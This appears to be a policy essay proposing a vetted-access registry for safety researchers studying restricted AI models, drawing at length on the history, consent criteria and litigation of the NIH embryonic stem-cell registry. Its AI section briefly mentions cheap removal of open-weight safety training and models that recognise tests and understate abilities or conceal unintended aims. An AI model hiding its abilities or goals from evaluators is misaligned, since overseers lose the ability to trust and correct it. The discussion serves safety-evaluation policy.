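# A registry for safety researchers' access to restricted AI models, modelled on the NIH stem-cell registry

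## Stem-cell lines, restricted AI models and the proposed comparison

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the United States government's medical research agency, describes itself on its *Public Access* page as the largest public funder of biomedical research in the world. Since 2009 it has kept its current public list of approved human embryonic stem-cell lines, the NIH Human Embryonic Stem Cell Registry. Scientists with NIH grants may spend the money on research with any listed line, but not on making new lines.

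AI companies have begun to withhold some of their most capable models from the general public. Outside researchers want to study these models for safety, and someone has to decide which researchers get access. The NIH registry is a possible template for that decision, but an awkward one, because the NIH approves stem-cell lines and an AI registry would have to approve people.

### Making a cell line and using one

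Human embryonic stem cells come from an embryo about five days old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Stem Cell Research*, such an embryo typically has 200 to 250 cells. Most of them form an outer layer, and the stem cells come from a cluster of 30 to 34 cells inside it. Scientists value these cells because they can keep dividing for a long time without specialising, and can later form any tissue in the body.

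*Stem Cell Basics*, an NIH primer, describes how a laboratory turns those few cells into a supply. Most of the embryos come from fertility clinic patients, who donate them for research. A technician moves the inner cells to a dish of nutrient broth, typically lined with mouse skin cells for them to stick to. This does not always work, but if the cells survive and crowd the dish, the technician spreads them over several fresh dishes, and repeats this for many months. The result is a cell line, a population of cells grown from one source that a laboratory can multiply, freeze and ship to others. Scientists call the creation of a new line derivation.

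Derivation destroys the embryo, because the researcher has to remove its outer layer to reach the cells inside. Opponents argue that derivation is wrong because an embryo is an innocent human being, and it is wrong to kill an innocent human being intentionally. Two replies from philosophers have not settled the matter. Some say that a five-day embryo is not yet an individual, since it can still split into twins until about day 14 or 15. Others accept that it is a human being but tie the right to life to capacities such as reasoning and self-awareness, which has the uncomfortable implication that newborn babies have no right to life either.

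Even if the opponents are right about derivation, their argument may not apply to most stem-cell research, since most investigators use cells from an existing pool that they did not help derive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the legal scholar John Robertson's comparison that a transplant surgeon may use a murder victim's organs without sharing in the murder. Opponents reply that nobody commits murder to supply surgeons, whereas a laboratory may well derive lines to supply researchers, so everyone who orders the cells adds to the demand. On this view, a user is blameless only if the laboratory would have made the line without any outside customers. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops went further in 2001 and warned that successful research would create demand for thousands more lines. That objection seems too broad, as the encyclopedia points out, because research on adult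 or animal stem cells, which nobody opposes, could raise the same demand.

Using a line is thus easier to defend than making one, and American policy rests on that difference. The NIH pays for research on listed lines, but a ban in force since the 1996 budget year stops it from paying for deriving new ones, as its *Stem Cell and Developmental Biology Policy* page explains. In January 2026 the registry held 503 lines, more than 200 of them with mutations associated with disease, according to an NIH notice (2026). The agency had added the last one in December 2023. In the same notice, the NIH paused its review of new lines while it considers whether other kinds of cell could replace embryonic ones, but scientists may still use the lines already listed.

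### Restricted models and safety research

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines weights as "the fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour". Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let people send queries to the model through a website or a programming interface.

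A developer that keeps a model's weights keeps some control over how people use the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) says the developer can monitor use, limit the rate of queries, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy, and a determined user can soon remove the copy's safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. That model is now old, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove.

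They also estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Withholding a model therefore delays risk more than it provides lasting safety. Any scheme for outside access also needs to be quick, because if a review body took a year over an application, it might clear a researcher to use a model when anyone could already download an equivalent.

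A restricted model is one that its developer offers only to chosen users or keeps inside the company. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and judged too dangerous for public release. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) reports that it found thousands of them across every major operating system and browser, and that it turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model. According to Just Security, Anthropic gave access to 11 founding partners and 40 further organisations to find and repair weaknesses in important software.

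Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts saw limited releases of this kind as marketing more than caution. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that selective access let both companies keep hacking abilities away from attackers and still make money from them. Caution and commercial interest would both lead a company to restrict access, so an outsider can hardly tell the two motives apart by watching what it does.

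Developers sometimes keep a restricted "helpful-only" version of a model they sell to the public. This version does not refuse dangerous requests, and it is important to safety researchers.

The Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers safety research ranging from designing trustworthy systems to preparing society for their failures. Much of that work needs no special access, but three kinds of study often require it.

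One is testing for dangerous abilities, for instance measuring how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do alone. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a released model can hide the upper limit of its abilities. A tester who gets only refusals may wrongly report that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A helpful-only version removes much of that risk.

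Researchers also try to work out how a model arrives at an answer by reading its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it handles a query. A chat window doesn't provide activations. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that testers with access to activations get more robust results than testers who can only send queries.

Another question is whether training produced the behaviour the developer intended. A model that can recognise a test may understate its harmful abilities or conceal aims its developer did not want, so good behaviour in the test is weak evidence that training worked as intended. The Singapore Consensus gives priority to evaluations that still work under those conditions, and to giving independent third parties secure access to carry them out.

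Bucknall and Trager reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They found that lack of access frequently limits research, and that researchers' access needs vary greatly between areas. Access that helps a tester would also help a criminal. Charnock and colleagues, for example, describe a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. They think that leaks by outside evaluators are unlikely and that safeguards already used in other industries can manage the security risks. That judgement assumes a company can choose its evaluators well, which is difficult.

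### The proposed design and its nearest relatives

Under an AI registry broadly modelled on the NIH's, a public body would publish a list of approved researchers and projects, along with the criteria for approval. A review panel would judge each application against those criteria. Approval would come at one of several levels, from ordinary queries to direct work on the weights, depending on what the project needed. Government funders would pay for work on a restricted model only if the researcher had approval at the right level.

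No published proposal appears to use the stem-cell registry as its template. Stem cells have also not been among the usual comparisons for AI governance. For example, RAND, an American research organisation, examined four historical precedents: nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

Several existing proposals contain parts of the design, and Toh and Jain's is probably the closest. They want regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to run three tiers of access, with the most capable systems open only to vetted organisations. Their detailed rules assign each system to the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field in which people use it, and a combined measure of its purpose and safety record. For vetting organisations, they offer general considerations, such as legitimate need and organisational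 responsibility, but no procedure for judging an applicant.

Biology offers a closer parallel for the role of public money. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who follow proper access procedures. This gives an incentive to the people who build the tools, whereas a rule modelled on the NIH's would restrict the people who study them.

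*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes a national list of AI models as a tool for governments. Like the NIH's list, it catalogues things, so it leaves open who may have access to them.

### Listing materials and vetting people

The NIH judges a stem-cell line by its origin, above all by whether the embryo's donors gave proper consent. Once a line is on the registry, any grantee may use it. Under the agency's grant rules on *Human Stem Cell Research*, applicants assure the NIH that their cells are on the registry and that they will respect any restrictions attached to the line. This step does not assess the applicant. The rules also forbid all grantees from doing some experiments, such as putting human stem cells into the early embryos of non-human primates.

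The NIH can disregard who uses a stem-cell line because the main objection is to the destruction of the embryo, which has already happened whichever laboratory uses the cells. With a restricted model, the feared harm lies in the future and depends heavily on the user. It is already known that Mythos exists and which company made it, but a review body would have to find out what an applicant intends to do, whether the applicant has the skill to do it safely, and whether thieves could break into the applicant's computers.

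Evidence of that sort is less conclusive than a signed consent form, and it goes out of date. A researcher can change employers or fall out with a sponsor, whereas the fact that a cell line was derived with proper consent never changes. Publication also creates a risk that a public list of cell lines does not, because a list of people with access to dangerous models would help anyone hoping to steal that access.

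*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates access for governments, for independent evaluators who test a model's safety and security, and for cybersecurity researchers and firms that use models for defence. Anthropic's first access list for Mythos served the last group. A firm that wants to repair its own software needs a capable model and little else, while a safety researcher may need a version without safeguards or a view of the model's internals, so approval for one purpose is little evidence of fitness for the other.

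The table sets the parts of the NIH arrangement beside their AI counterparts.

| Part | NIH registry | Counterpart for restricted AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Item listed | Cell lines | Researchers or projects, each matched to a model and a level of access |
| Ground of judgement | Origin of the line, above all the donors' consent | Trustworthiness, competence and security of the applicant, weighed against the danger of the model |
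| Who decides | The NIH | At present mainly the company that built the model; under the proposal, a review panel |
| What enforces it | A condition on NIH grants | At present the company's control of its servers and its contracts; under the proposal, also a condition on public grants |
| Who holds the material | Suppliers outside the NIH | The company |

The NIH's form, *Request for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Line*, provides for either an administrative review or a review by a working group. Enforcement matters more for the comparison. The NIH rule is a funding condition, so it binds only those who take the money. An academic safety researcher may well depend on a public grant, but an AI company does not need one, and a condition on the researcher's grant does not oblige the company to open its model.

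The stem-cell registry had a milder version of the same gap. An earlier edition of the NIH list gave contact details for suppliers such as BresaGen and marked those with no lines available to ship. A scientist could therefore have a grant and choose an eligible line, but still have to get the cells from their owner.

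## How the NIH decides which cell lines are eligible

The NIH's first registry opened in 2001 and relied on the supplier's word that a cell line was eligible. Under the rules of the second, which replaced it in 2009, the supplier must submit documents from the fertility clinic, and NIH staff or a panel of experts read them before the line is listed.

### The 2001 criteria

At 9 p.m. Eastern time on 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on lines that already existed. Under NIH's *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research* (2001), a laboratory had to have begun deriving the line by that time, by removing the inner cells so that the embryo could no longer develop. The line had to come from an embryo that a clinic had created for reproduction and that was no longer needed for that purpose. The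 donors had to have given informed consent, without financial inducement.

The cut-off partly answered the objection that funding research encourages laboratories to destroy embryos. Lines from embryos destroyed after the announcement were ineligible, so a laboratory could not gain federally funded customers by creating a new line.

A supplier got a line listed by signing an assurance that the line met the criteria, and kept the supporting paperwork in case the NIH asked for it. An August 2004 edition of the list, NIH's *Information on Eligibility Criteria for Federal Funding of Research*, includes a warning that the suppliers' information "has not been independently verified by the NIH". The registry had 72 entries from 11 institutions when it opened in November 2001, according to BioCentury's *NIH posts stem cell registry* (2001). Some entries were cells that nobody had yet grown into a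 working line, and several never became one.

### The consent rules of 2009

President Barack Obama's executive order of March 2009 led to new rules without a cut-off date. The NIH published a draft in April, received about 49,000 comments, and issued its final Guidelines on 7 July. The Federal Register (2009), the government's official journal, contains the Guidelines and the agency's replies to the comments.

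Some commenters thought the NIH did not need to examine lines. American research institutions already have review boards, committees that vet studies involving human subjects, and these could have checked the donors' consent. The NIH replied that standards varied too much from place to place. It also pointed out that if local boards decided, the NIH would not approve particular lines, so there would be nothing to list on a registry. Commenters had asked for a registry so that scientists applying for grants would not each have to prove the origin of the same cells. A registry of AI researchers would save less work, since the panel would have to examine each applicant individually.

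The Guidelines accept only embryos that a clinic made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for reproduction and that the patients no longer needed. They exclude embryos made for research or by cloning. The NIH saw broad public support for using spare IVF embryos but no similar consensus on other sources. Embryos that a clinic has rejected after genetic testing qualify, which matters to scientists who want lines with disease mutations.

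In its instructions for applicants, the NIH divides the requirements into 15 elements. The first two are the embryo's origin in fertility treatment and the donors' voluntary written consent to research. Another six concern the way the clinic and the researchers behaved:

- The clinic explained every option it offered for unused embryos.
- Nobody offered payment, in cash or in kind.
- The clinic had a policy that refusing to donate would not affect a patient's care.
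- Researchers had no influence on the decision to create the embryos, and the treating doctor and the researcher were different people where practicable.
- The patients consented at the time of the donation, even if they had earlier said that they meant to donate.
- The patients knew that they could withdraw until a laboratory derived the cells, or until nobody could any longer link the embryo to them.

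The remaining seven are things the donors had to know before they agreed. They had to know that a laboratory would use the embryos to make stem cells, what would happen to the embryos in the process, and that the cells might last for many years. The clinic also had to tell them that they could not choose who would benefit, that they should expect no direct medical benefit, that they would get no share of any profits, and whether researchers could see information identifying them.

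None of the 15 elements concerns the scientific value of a line or the people who will work with it. If a couple used another person's egg or sperm, the Guidelines require consent only from the couple, whom the NIH considers responsible for creating the embryo. Akst's *Unethical Stem Cells?* later reported on a review suggesting that some approved lines came from egg or sperm donors who had not properly consented. The Guidelines would not disqualify a line for that reason alone.

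### Filing a request

An organisation that wants a line listed fills in an online form and uploads its evidence. NIH's *Request for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Line to be Approved for Use* estimates that this takes 17 hours on average, including collecting the documents. A senior official of the organisation must certify the request.

The evidence consists mainly of consent forms, clinic policies and records of ethics approval. These must have been in use when the patients donated, because a policy written later would not show how the clinic treated those patients. The applicant also states where and in what year the patients donated, whether other scientists will be able to get the line, and any limits on its use. The NIH says that giving the number of a grant that might use the line does not affect its decision.

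Applicants have to remove donors' names and leave out commercial secrets, because the NIH may publish everything they send. It would be harder to publish applications to an AI registry, because they would have to describe the researcher's computer security and possibly the weaknesses of an unreleased model.

### Two routes to approval

The simpler route is administrative review, in which NIH staff check the documents against the 15 elements. Every line from an embryo donated in the United States on or after 7 July 2009 must go through this review and meet all 15 elements.

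Many older lines would have failed that standard because the clinics they came from had obtained proper consent under other rules, on forms that lacked some of the wording the NIH now wanted. Commenters asked the agency to accept all existing lines automatically, or at least those eligible under the Bush policy. The NIH refused, but it created a second route for lines from embryos donated before the Guidelines took effect.

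On this route, a Working Group of outside experts and an NIH scientist reviews the file. In June 2010 it had nine members, most of them physicians, with one from a law school. The embryo must still be a spare one from fertility treatment, and the donors must still have given voluntary written consent to research. Beyond these two requirements, the group weighs the principles behind the 15 elements, the federal rules on human research, and whether the donors knew their other options, received any inducement, and understood what would happen to the embryos. The group reports to the Advisory Committee to the Director, which makes a recommendation to the NIH Director, who decides.

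NIH's *Report to the Advisory Committee to the Director* (2010) describes one such review, of H1, a line from embryos donated in 1998. The supplier, the WiCell Research Institute in Wisconsin, had not submitted the patients' consent forms for fertility treatment and embryo freezing. Without them, the group could not tell whether the patients had been deciding about fresh embryos, which would have given them less time to think, or whether anyone had explained the alternatives. It voted unanimously to wait. WiCell then sent the missing forms, with the research plan and a record of the review board's discussion, and the group voted unanimously in favour. The NIH approved H1 on 29 January 2010, 11 days after the group's report.

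An applicant who is unsure which route applies can start with administrative review, and the NIH will pass the file to the Working Group if the line is eligible for the group's review. The agency did this with two Indian lines from embryos donated in 2007, according to the group's December report (NIH, 2010).

Foreign lines from before July 2009 can take either route. For later foreign donations, the applicant must meet all 15 elements or show that the other country's rules protect donors at least as well. If the applicant chooses the second option, the Working Group advises on whether the protections are equivalent. The NIH allowed this option because foreign governments might be unable or unwilling to change their donation rules to match American ones.

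Even before that test applied, the group had to assess foreign donation practices. NIH's *Reports to the ACD for June 9, 2011 Meeting* (2011) describes three lines from the Hadassah medical centre in Jerusalem, made from embryos donated between 2006 and 2008. Israeli couples could not give spare embryos to another couple, so the clinic had not offered that option. The group did not count this against the lines, but it asked whether the donors had received the forms in a language they were comfortable with and how the hospital protected their blood test results. Hadassah's answers satisfied the members, and the NIH approved the lines in June 2011.

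### Refusals and limits on use

The largest refusal in the early records concerned the Reproductive Genetics Institute, a private clinic in Chicago that submitted 47 lines. Of these, 42 carried mutations that cause disease, which might have made them unusually useful to science. *Report from ACD Working Group for Human Embryonic Stem Cell (hESC) Review* (Botkin, 2010) describes the problems with the submission: the clinic's review board had not re-examined the research every year, and donors had signed a promise never to sue over their participation in the study.

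The members disagreed about that promise. A minority read it as a statement about profits, because it was under the heading "Discoveries and Patents". The majority thought it appeared to waive donors' right to sue for negligence, which federal rules on human research do not allow in a consent form. The group recommended refusal, but offered to reconsider if the clinic obtained new consent without the clause.

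On 21 June 2010 the NIH Director rejected a request to approve a large number of cell lines. California Healthline's *NIH Rejects Use of 42 Stem Cell Lines for Federal Research* appears to describe this decision. It gives the number as 42 and does not name the clinic, but the date and the eight lines approved at the same time match. Scientists with private funding could still use the rejected lines.

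Smaller defects could also lead the NIH to reject a line. The Director refused one Harvard line because the patients had donated the embryo during a short lapse in the review board's approval. The Working Group referred to that decision in 2011, when it considered RNJ7, a line from the company Reprogenetics. The company had asked the donors to sign a new form allowing commercial use, and they had not replied. The group split four to four on whether their silence cast doubt on the original consent. It then learned that Reprogenetics had sent the NIH the wrong form. The one the donors had signed in 2008 dated from 2002 and no longer had ethics approval. The group voted unanimously against the line, although it backed three others from the same company.

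During that review, members also noticed that Reprogenetics placed extreme restrictions on who could get its cells. They passed the matter to NIH staff, because their task was only to judge whether the derivation was ethical.

Approval can come with limits. In December 2009 the advisory committee considered 27 other lines from Harvard. The donors had agreed to research on how certain tissues form in the embryo, with a focus on the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas. Harvard's review board had allowed broader use, but the committee recommended that federal money pay only for projects that followed the wording of the consent forms (Akst, 2009, *27 more hESC lines head for OK*). The NIH approved the lines ten days later, though the registry's main table gives only the approval date, not the terms.

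A supplier can set limits too. In its application for a line called CT4, the University of Connecticut stated that nobody would breed animals that had received transplants of the cells. The NIH approved CT4 in June 2010. An AI registry could set similar limits by approving a researcher for one project on one model and ruling out particular experiments.

The public registry gives each approved line a number, which scientists quote in their grant applications, and names its supplier and any restrictions. Separate lists show lines under review, lines the NIH has refused, and organisations that have begun an application but not finished it. The list of refusals gives the line, the applicant and the date, but not the reason, which readers have to look up in the Working Group's reports.

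### H9 and the growth of the list

The decision not to carry over the old lines excluded H9, the line scientists used most. Kelly (2010), in *NIH reapproves WiCell's H9 and three other Wisconsin stem cell lines*, reports that H9 had accounted for 40 per cent of orders at the National Stem Cell Bank and appeared in more than 550 publications. Its supplier, WiCell, had to apply again with the same documents as for a new line, although no review had found fault with H9.

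The embryo used to derive H9 had come from Israel more than a decade earlier, so WiCell needed time to find the records, with help from the Israeli doctor who had provided the embryo, and translate them from Hebrew. The NIH approved H9 on 27 April 2010, more than nine months after the new rules took effect.

Accounts differ on how much the delay disrupted research. In *Popular hESC line approved* (Akst, 2010), WiCell's executive director, Erik Forsberg, said that approval would restart research and clinical projects that had been on hold since July 2009. NIH Director Francis Collins said in a statement (NIH, 2010) that scientists could now continue their studies "without interruption". Forsberg had an interest in selling the cells, and Collins in defending the policy, so neither is an ideal source.

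The new registry had no lines until 2 December 2009, when the NIH approved the first 13 by administrative review. Eleven came from Children's Hospital Boston and two from Rockefeller University. George Daley, whose Boston laboratory made the 11, said his lines were among the first mainly because he had applied the day after the NIH called for new lines. *NIH OKs 13 stem cell lines* (Akst, 2009) reported that the NIH had by then awarded 31 grants, worth $21 million, to scientists who could not start the work until they had an eligible line.

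The table combines BioCentury's count for 2001 and California Healthline's for June 2010 with figures from the NIH.

| Date | Lines listed |
|---|---|
| November 2001 (old registry) | 72, some of them not yet working lines |
| 2 December 2009 (new registry) | 13 |
| 14 December 2009 | 40 |
| 27 April 2010 | 64 |
| 21 June 2010 | 75 |
| 16 February 2013 | 200, three of them on hold |
| January 2026 | 503 |

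The list grew by about 60 lines a year until February 2013, and by an average of under 30 a year from then until the last addition in December 2023.

The three lines on hold in 2013 were among the first 13. The NIH told grantees not to use them while it considered changing its definition of a human embryonic stem cell. The NIH could therefore suspend the use of a line on the registry even if the line's consent documents had passed review.

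### The pause of January 2026

On 23 January 2026 the NIH stopped reviewing new lines. In its notice, the agency cited a fall in applications and pointed out that its support for embryonic stem-cell research had been roughly level since 2019. Support for research on induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult cells, was still rising. The agency invited comments until 24 April.

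ISSCR (2026), the main scientific society in the field, asked the NIH to lift the pause, arguing that reprogrammed cells cannot fully replace embryonic ones and that future lines might fill gaps in the present list. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, reports that the society also pointed to late-stage trials of treatments for type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease that use cells derived from embryonic lines. The Council on Governmental Relations, which represents more than 230 research institutions, asked for continued support for existing and new lines.

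FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, accepted that the present lines are enough for one common purpose, checking whether reprogrammed cells can form every tissue. It still wanted the pause lifted so that the registry could keep up with the science, but it also asked the NIH to set scientific criteria for deciding when a new line is necessary.

Those criteria would be a real change, because since 2009 applicants have had to show that the donors consented properly but not that anyone needs the line. The NIH cited scientific need when it paused new listings, but it set no test of need that an individual line could pass.

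Opponents of embryo research, including the Charlotte Lozier Institute in its *Public Comment* (2026), applauded the decision to re-evaluate federal funding. The ISSCR responded to the moral case by saying that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", since federal money already cannot pay for deriving cell lines. That claim seems too strong, because a laboratory has less reason to make a new line if federally funded scientists cannot use it.

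The NIH closed the comment period on 24 April as planned, and no later decision on the pause has come to light.

The pause has probably done little harm so far, because the list had not grown for two years before it began, but it shows how easily an agency can close a registry of this kind. The NIH did not change the Guidelines, so a new line can still meet every published requirement, but nobody will review it. The agency imposed the pause through a notice that took effect before the public had commented and set no date for reviews to resume. The 2009 executive order says only that the NIH "may" support stem-cell research, which gave applicants little basis for an appeal.

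Stem-cell scientists can keep working with the listed lines during a freeze on reviews. A freeze would be worse for AI researchers if their approvals applied to particular models, because it would shut them out of every model released after it began. Within a year, their approvals might cover only models that companies had already replaced. The founding rules of an AI registry would therefore need to state who may suspend reviews, on what grounds, and the date on which reviews resume unless the agency publishes a new decision.

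## The funding rule: paying for research on cell lines but not for making them

Congress passed the ban on federal money for making new lines before any human embryonic stem-cell line existed. The ban does not mention stem cells, and officials and judges argued until 2013 about whether it also covers research on cells that someone else has already taken from an embryo.

### The Dickey-Wicker amendment

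In 1994 an advisory panel told the NIH that it was acceptable to fund some research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, including work on stem cells. Congress disagreed, and according to *Biotechnology of Human Disorders*, the House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on such funding in July 1995. Two Republican members, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, had proposed it.

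The Dickey-Wicker amendment is a rider, a condition Congress attaches to the yearly law funding the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department. Congress must renew it every year, and has done so since 1996.

The amendment stops the department from paying for "the creation of a human embryo or embryos for research purposes". It also stops the department from paying for "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed", discarded, or knowingly put at more risk than federal rules allow for research on a fetus in the womb. It defines an embryo as any organism that comes from human eggs, sperm or ordinary body cells by fertilisation, cloning or any other method.

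These restrictions apply only to spending, so a laboratory that destroys embryos with private money does not break the amendment. At a hearing in 2010, Wicker, by then a senator, said that if anyone was to do embryonic stem-cell research, taxpayers should not pay for it.

### The 1999 opinion that stem cells are not embryos

In November 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin reported that his group had isolated human embryonic stem cells without money from the health department. Other scientists could now apply for NIH grants to study such cells, so its director, Harold Varmus, asked the department's lawyers whether the amendment allowed such grants. In *Federal Funding for Research Involving Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Rabb, 1999), the department's general counsel advised that it did.

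Harriet Rabb's argument depended on the definition of an embryo. The amendment protects only organisms but does not define the word, so she used a scientific dictionary's definition, an individual that can carry out all the functions of life. A stem cell can become a blood cell or an insulin-producing cell, but it could not grow into a human being even if a doctor placed it in a uterus. It is therefore not an organism, and research on it is not research on an embryo. Rabb noted that every witness who gave an opinion on this point at a recent Senate hearing had agreed, including an official of the Catholic bishops' conference.

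That agreement settled little, because opponents of the research did not need to show that stem cells were embryos. The amendment bars "research in which" embryos are destroyed, and a study of stem cells might count as part of such research because someone had to destroy an embryo to obtain the cells. Rabb hardly discussed this reading. Members of the U.S. Congress (1999) wrote to the health secretary that February to object that the NIH was about to fund research that relied on destroying embryos.

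Varmus accepted that the amendment still ruled out funding for derivation. California Healthline's *STEM CELLS* reported him as saying that scientists could not use federal money to obtain new cells by destroying embryos. NIH grants still follow his distinction between using cells and deriving them.

### Three presidents, three versions of the line

The NIH put the distinction into its first set of rules, *National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Research Using Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2000). The guidelines allowed grants for research on cell lines made from embryos left over from fertility treatment, if the donors had consented. The agency had not funded any such research when President Clinton left office, and early in 2001 President Bush told it not to use the rules.

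Bush's policy of August 2001 kept the distinction and added the cut-off date. He said federal money could support research on existing lines because "the life and death decision has already been made" for the embryos they came from. Alex Azar, the department's next general counsel, defended the policy in a legal opinion of January 2002. *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, summarises his argument. Rabb had relied on the word "embryo", but Azar looked at the phrase "research in which" and took "in" to mean "during the course of". He concluded that the policy was lawful because it paid only for work on lines that already existed and gave nobody an incentive to destroy more embryos.

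President Obama's Executive Order 13505 removed Bush's limits in March 2009. It allowed the NIH to support stem-cell research "to the extent permitted by law", so the amendment still applied. The NIH's new Guidelines dropped the cut-off date and relied on the donors' consent instead. This gave up the argument that NIH money created no incentive to make new lines, since a laboratory could now make one and have it listed. The agency returned to Rabb's position that stem cells are not embryos, and added that Congress had kept renewing the amendment knowing that the department had paid for stem-cell research since 2001.

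### Sherley v. Sebelius

Opponents sued in August 2009, a month after the Guidelines came out. The plaintiffs included James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, two scientists who worked with adult stem cells. Stanford Law School's *Are We There Yet* (2012) also lists an agency that arranges for couples to adopt spare embryos, and two couples who wanted to use it. Stanford Law School's *Good News for Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2011) lists unnamed embryos as plaintiffs too.

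Judge Lamberth of the district court dismissed the case that October because none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a direct injury that a court could remedy. In June 2010 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, revived it for the two scientists alone. Although the underlying dispute was about the moral status of embryos, the scientists had standing because they competed with embryonic stem-cell researchers for limited NIH money and the new Guidelines had made that competition harder.

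On 23 August 2010 Lamberth issued a preliminary injunction, which barred the NIH from funding research under the Guidelines while the case continued. He held that "research" in the amendment could only mean a systematic investigation that includes development, testing and evaluation, a definition he took from the department's own rules on human subjects. On that reading, derivation is the first stage of every stem-cell study, and the ban covers every stage, not just the "piece of research" in which someone destroys the embryo. The order threatened scientists who were halfway through projects planned around several years of NIH money. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the government's appeal.

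In April 2011 the appeals court cancelled the injunction by two votes to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011) held that "research" can mean either a long process or a single project, so the amendment was ambiguous. Judges at that time accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable, a practice known as Chevron deference. The majority gave several reasons for finding the NIH's interpretation reasonable:

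- The amendment is in the present tense. It bars research "in which" embryos "are" destroyed, and not research "for which" embryos "were" destroyed.
- The NIH decides on grants by looking at what the applicant proposes to do. If the proposal includes derivation, the agency has to reject it, but a derivation that someone else finished years ago is not part of the proposal.
- On the plaintiffs' view, one derivation would count as part of perhaps hundreds of later projects by other scientists.
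- Congress had renewed the amendment every year without changing it, although three administrations had interpreted it as allowing research on existing lines. The plaintiffs conceded that their own reading would have made even Bush's policy illegal.

Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that research is a sequence of steps and that people derive stem cells only to study them. She noted that Congress had barred the "creation" of embryos for research in the first clause and could easily have barred their "destruction" for research in the second, but chose the broader word "research". She also challenged the argument from tense by citing a law that lets the Navy replace a medal that "is stolen, lost, or destroyed", where the present tense plainly refers to something that has already happened.

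The medal example makes the argument from tense look weak. The argument from renewal is harder to answer, and a House report from October 2001 strengthens it. According to the report, the amendment should not be read as limiting federal support for research using cell lines on the NIH registry. But this supports Bush's policy more than the 2009 Guidelines, because the report referred to research that followed the policy "outlined by the President", which then included the cut-off date.

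After the appeals ruling, Lamberth decided the case for the government in July 2011. The scientists appealed again and lost in August 2012. The Supreme Court refused to hear their final appeal on 7 January 2013 (U.S. Supreme Court, 2012).

The government's victory was narrower than that sequence suggests. In the D.C. Circuit's *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012), the three judges upheld the Guidelines mainly because the same court had already decided the question in 2011. Two of them, Judges Henderson and Brown, wrote separately that the court should not have deferred to the NIH, since the amendment applies to several agencies and Congress had not put the NIH in charge of it. Henderson would have struck the Guidelines down, while Brown would have upheld them because Congress had accepted the NIH's practice for so long. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, though it left earlier rulings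 in place. A new challenger would have to overcome the 2011 decision, but a court considering the question afresh would not have to defer to the NIH.

The 2012 ruling also rejected a procedural complaint about the NIH's failure to reply to comments that opposed all funding of embryonic stem-cell research. The court reasoned that the President had ordered the agency to expand the research, so those comments had no bearing on how to carry out the order. Brown agreed with the result but worried that agencies could use the same reasoning to ignore anyone who disagreed with the President.

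### Whether paying for use creates demand for derivation

The scientists in *Sherley* based a legal argument on the old objection about demand for new lines. They said that by awarding grants, the federal government encourages laboratories to derive more lines and so knowingly puts embryos at risk, which the amendment forbids. The appeals court replied in 2012 that the funded project itself puts no embryo at risk, and that the amendment does not ban research merely because it gives someone else an incentive to destroy embryos.

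The judges' reply concerns the wording of a law. They did not find that the incentive was absent or small, so the ruling leaves the moral objection unanswered. Federal policymakers have answered it in three other ways.

The cut-off date was the most direct safeguard, but it removed the incentive to derive new lines only if laboratories believed it would last. A new administration could reverse the policy, and a laboratory that derived a line in 2005 in the hope that the next president would do so would have guessed correctly.

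The 2009 Guidelines rely instead on keeping researchers out of the couple's decision to create embryos, and on specific consent when the embryos are donated. Demand from scientists can therefore affect what happens to spare embryos, but it should not lead a clinic to create extra ones.

The strength of that answer depends on what would otherwise have happened to the embryo. If the clinic would have discarded it, research destroys no embryo that would have survived. If the couple would have given it to another couple, research may have prevented a birth, which explains why an adoption agency joined the lawsuit. Some commenters in 2009 wanted the NIH to make couples put their embryos up for adoption before they could donate them to research, or at least to guarantee them that option. The NIH replied in the Federal Register that a clinic has to explain only the options it offers.

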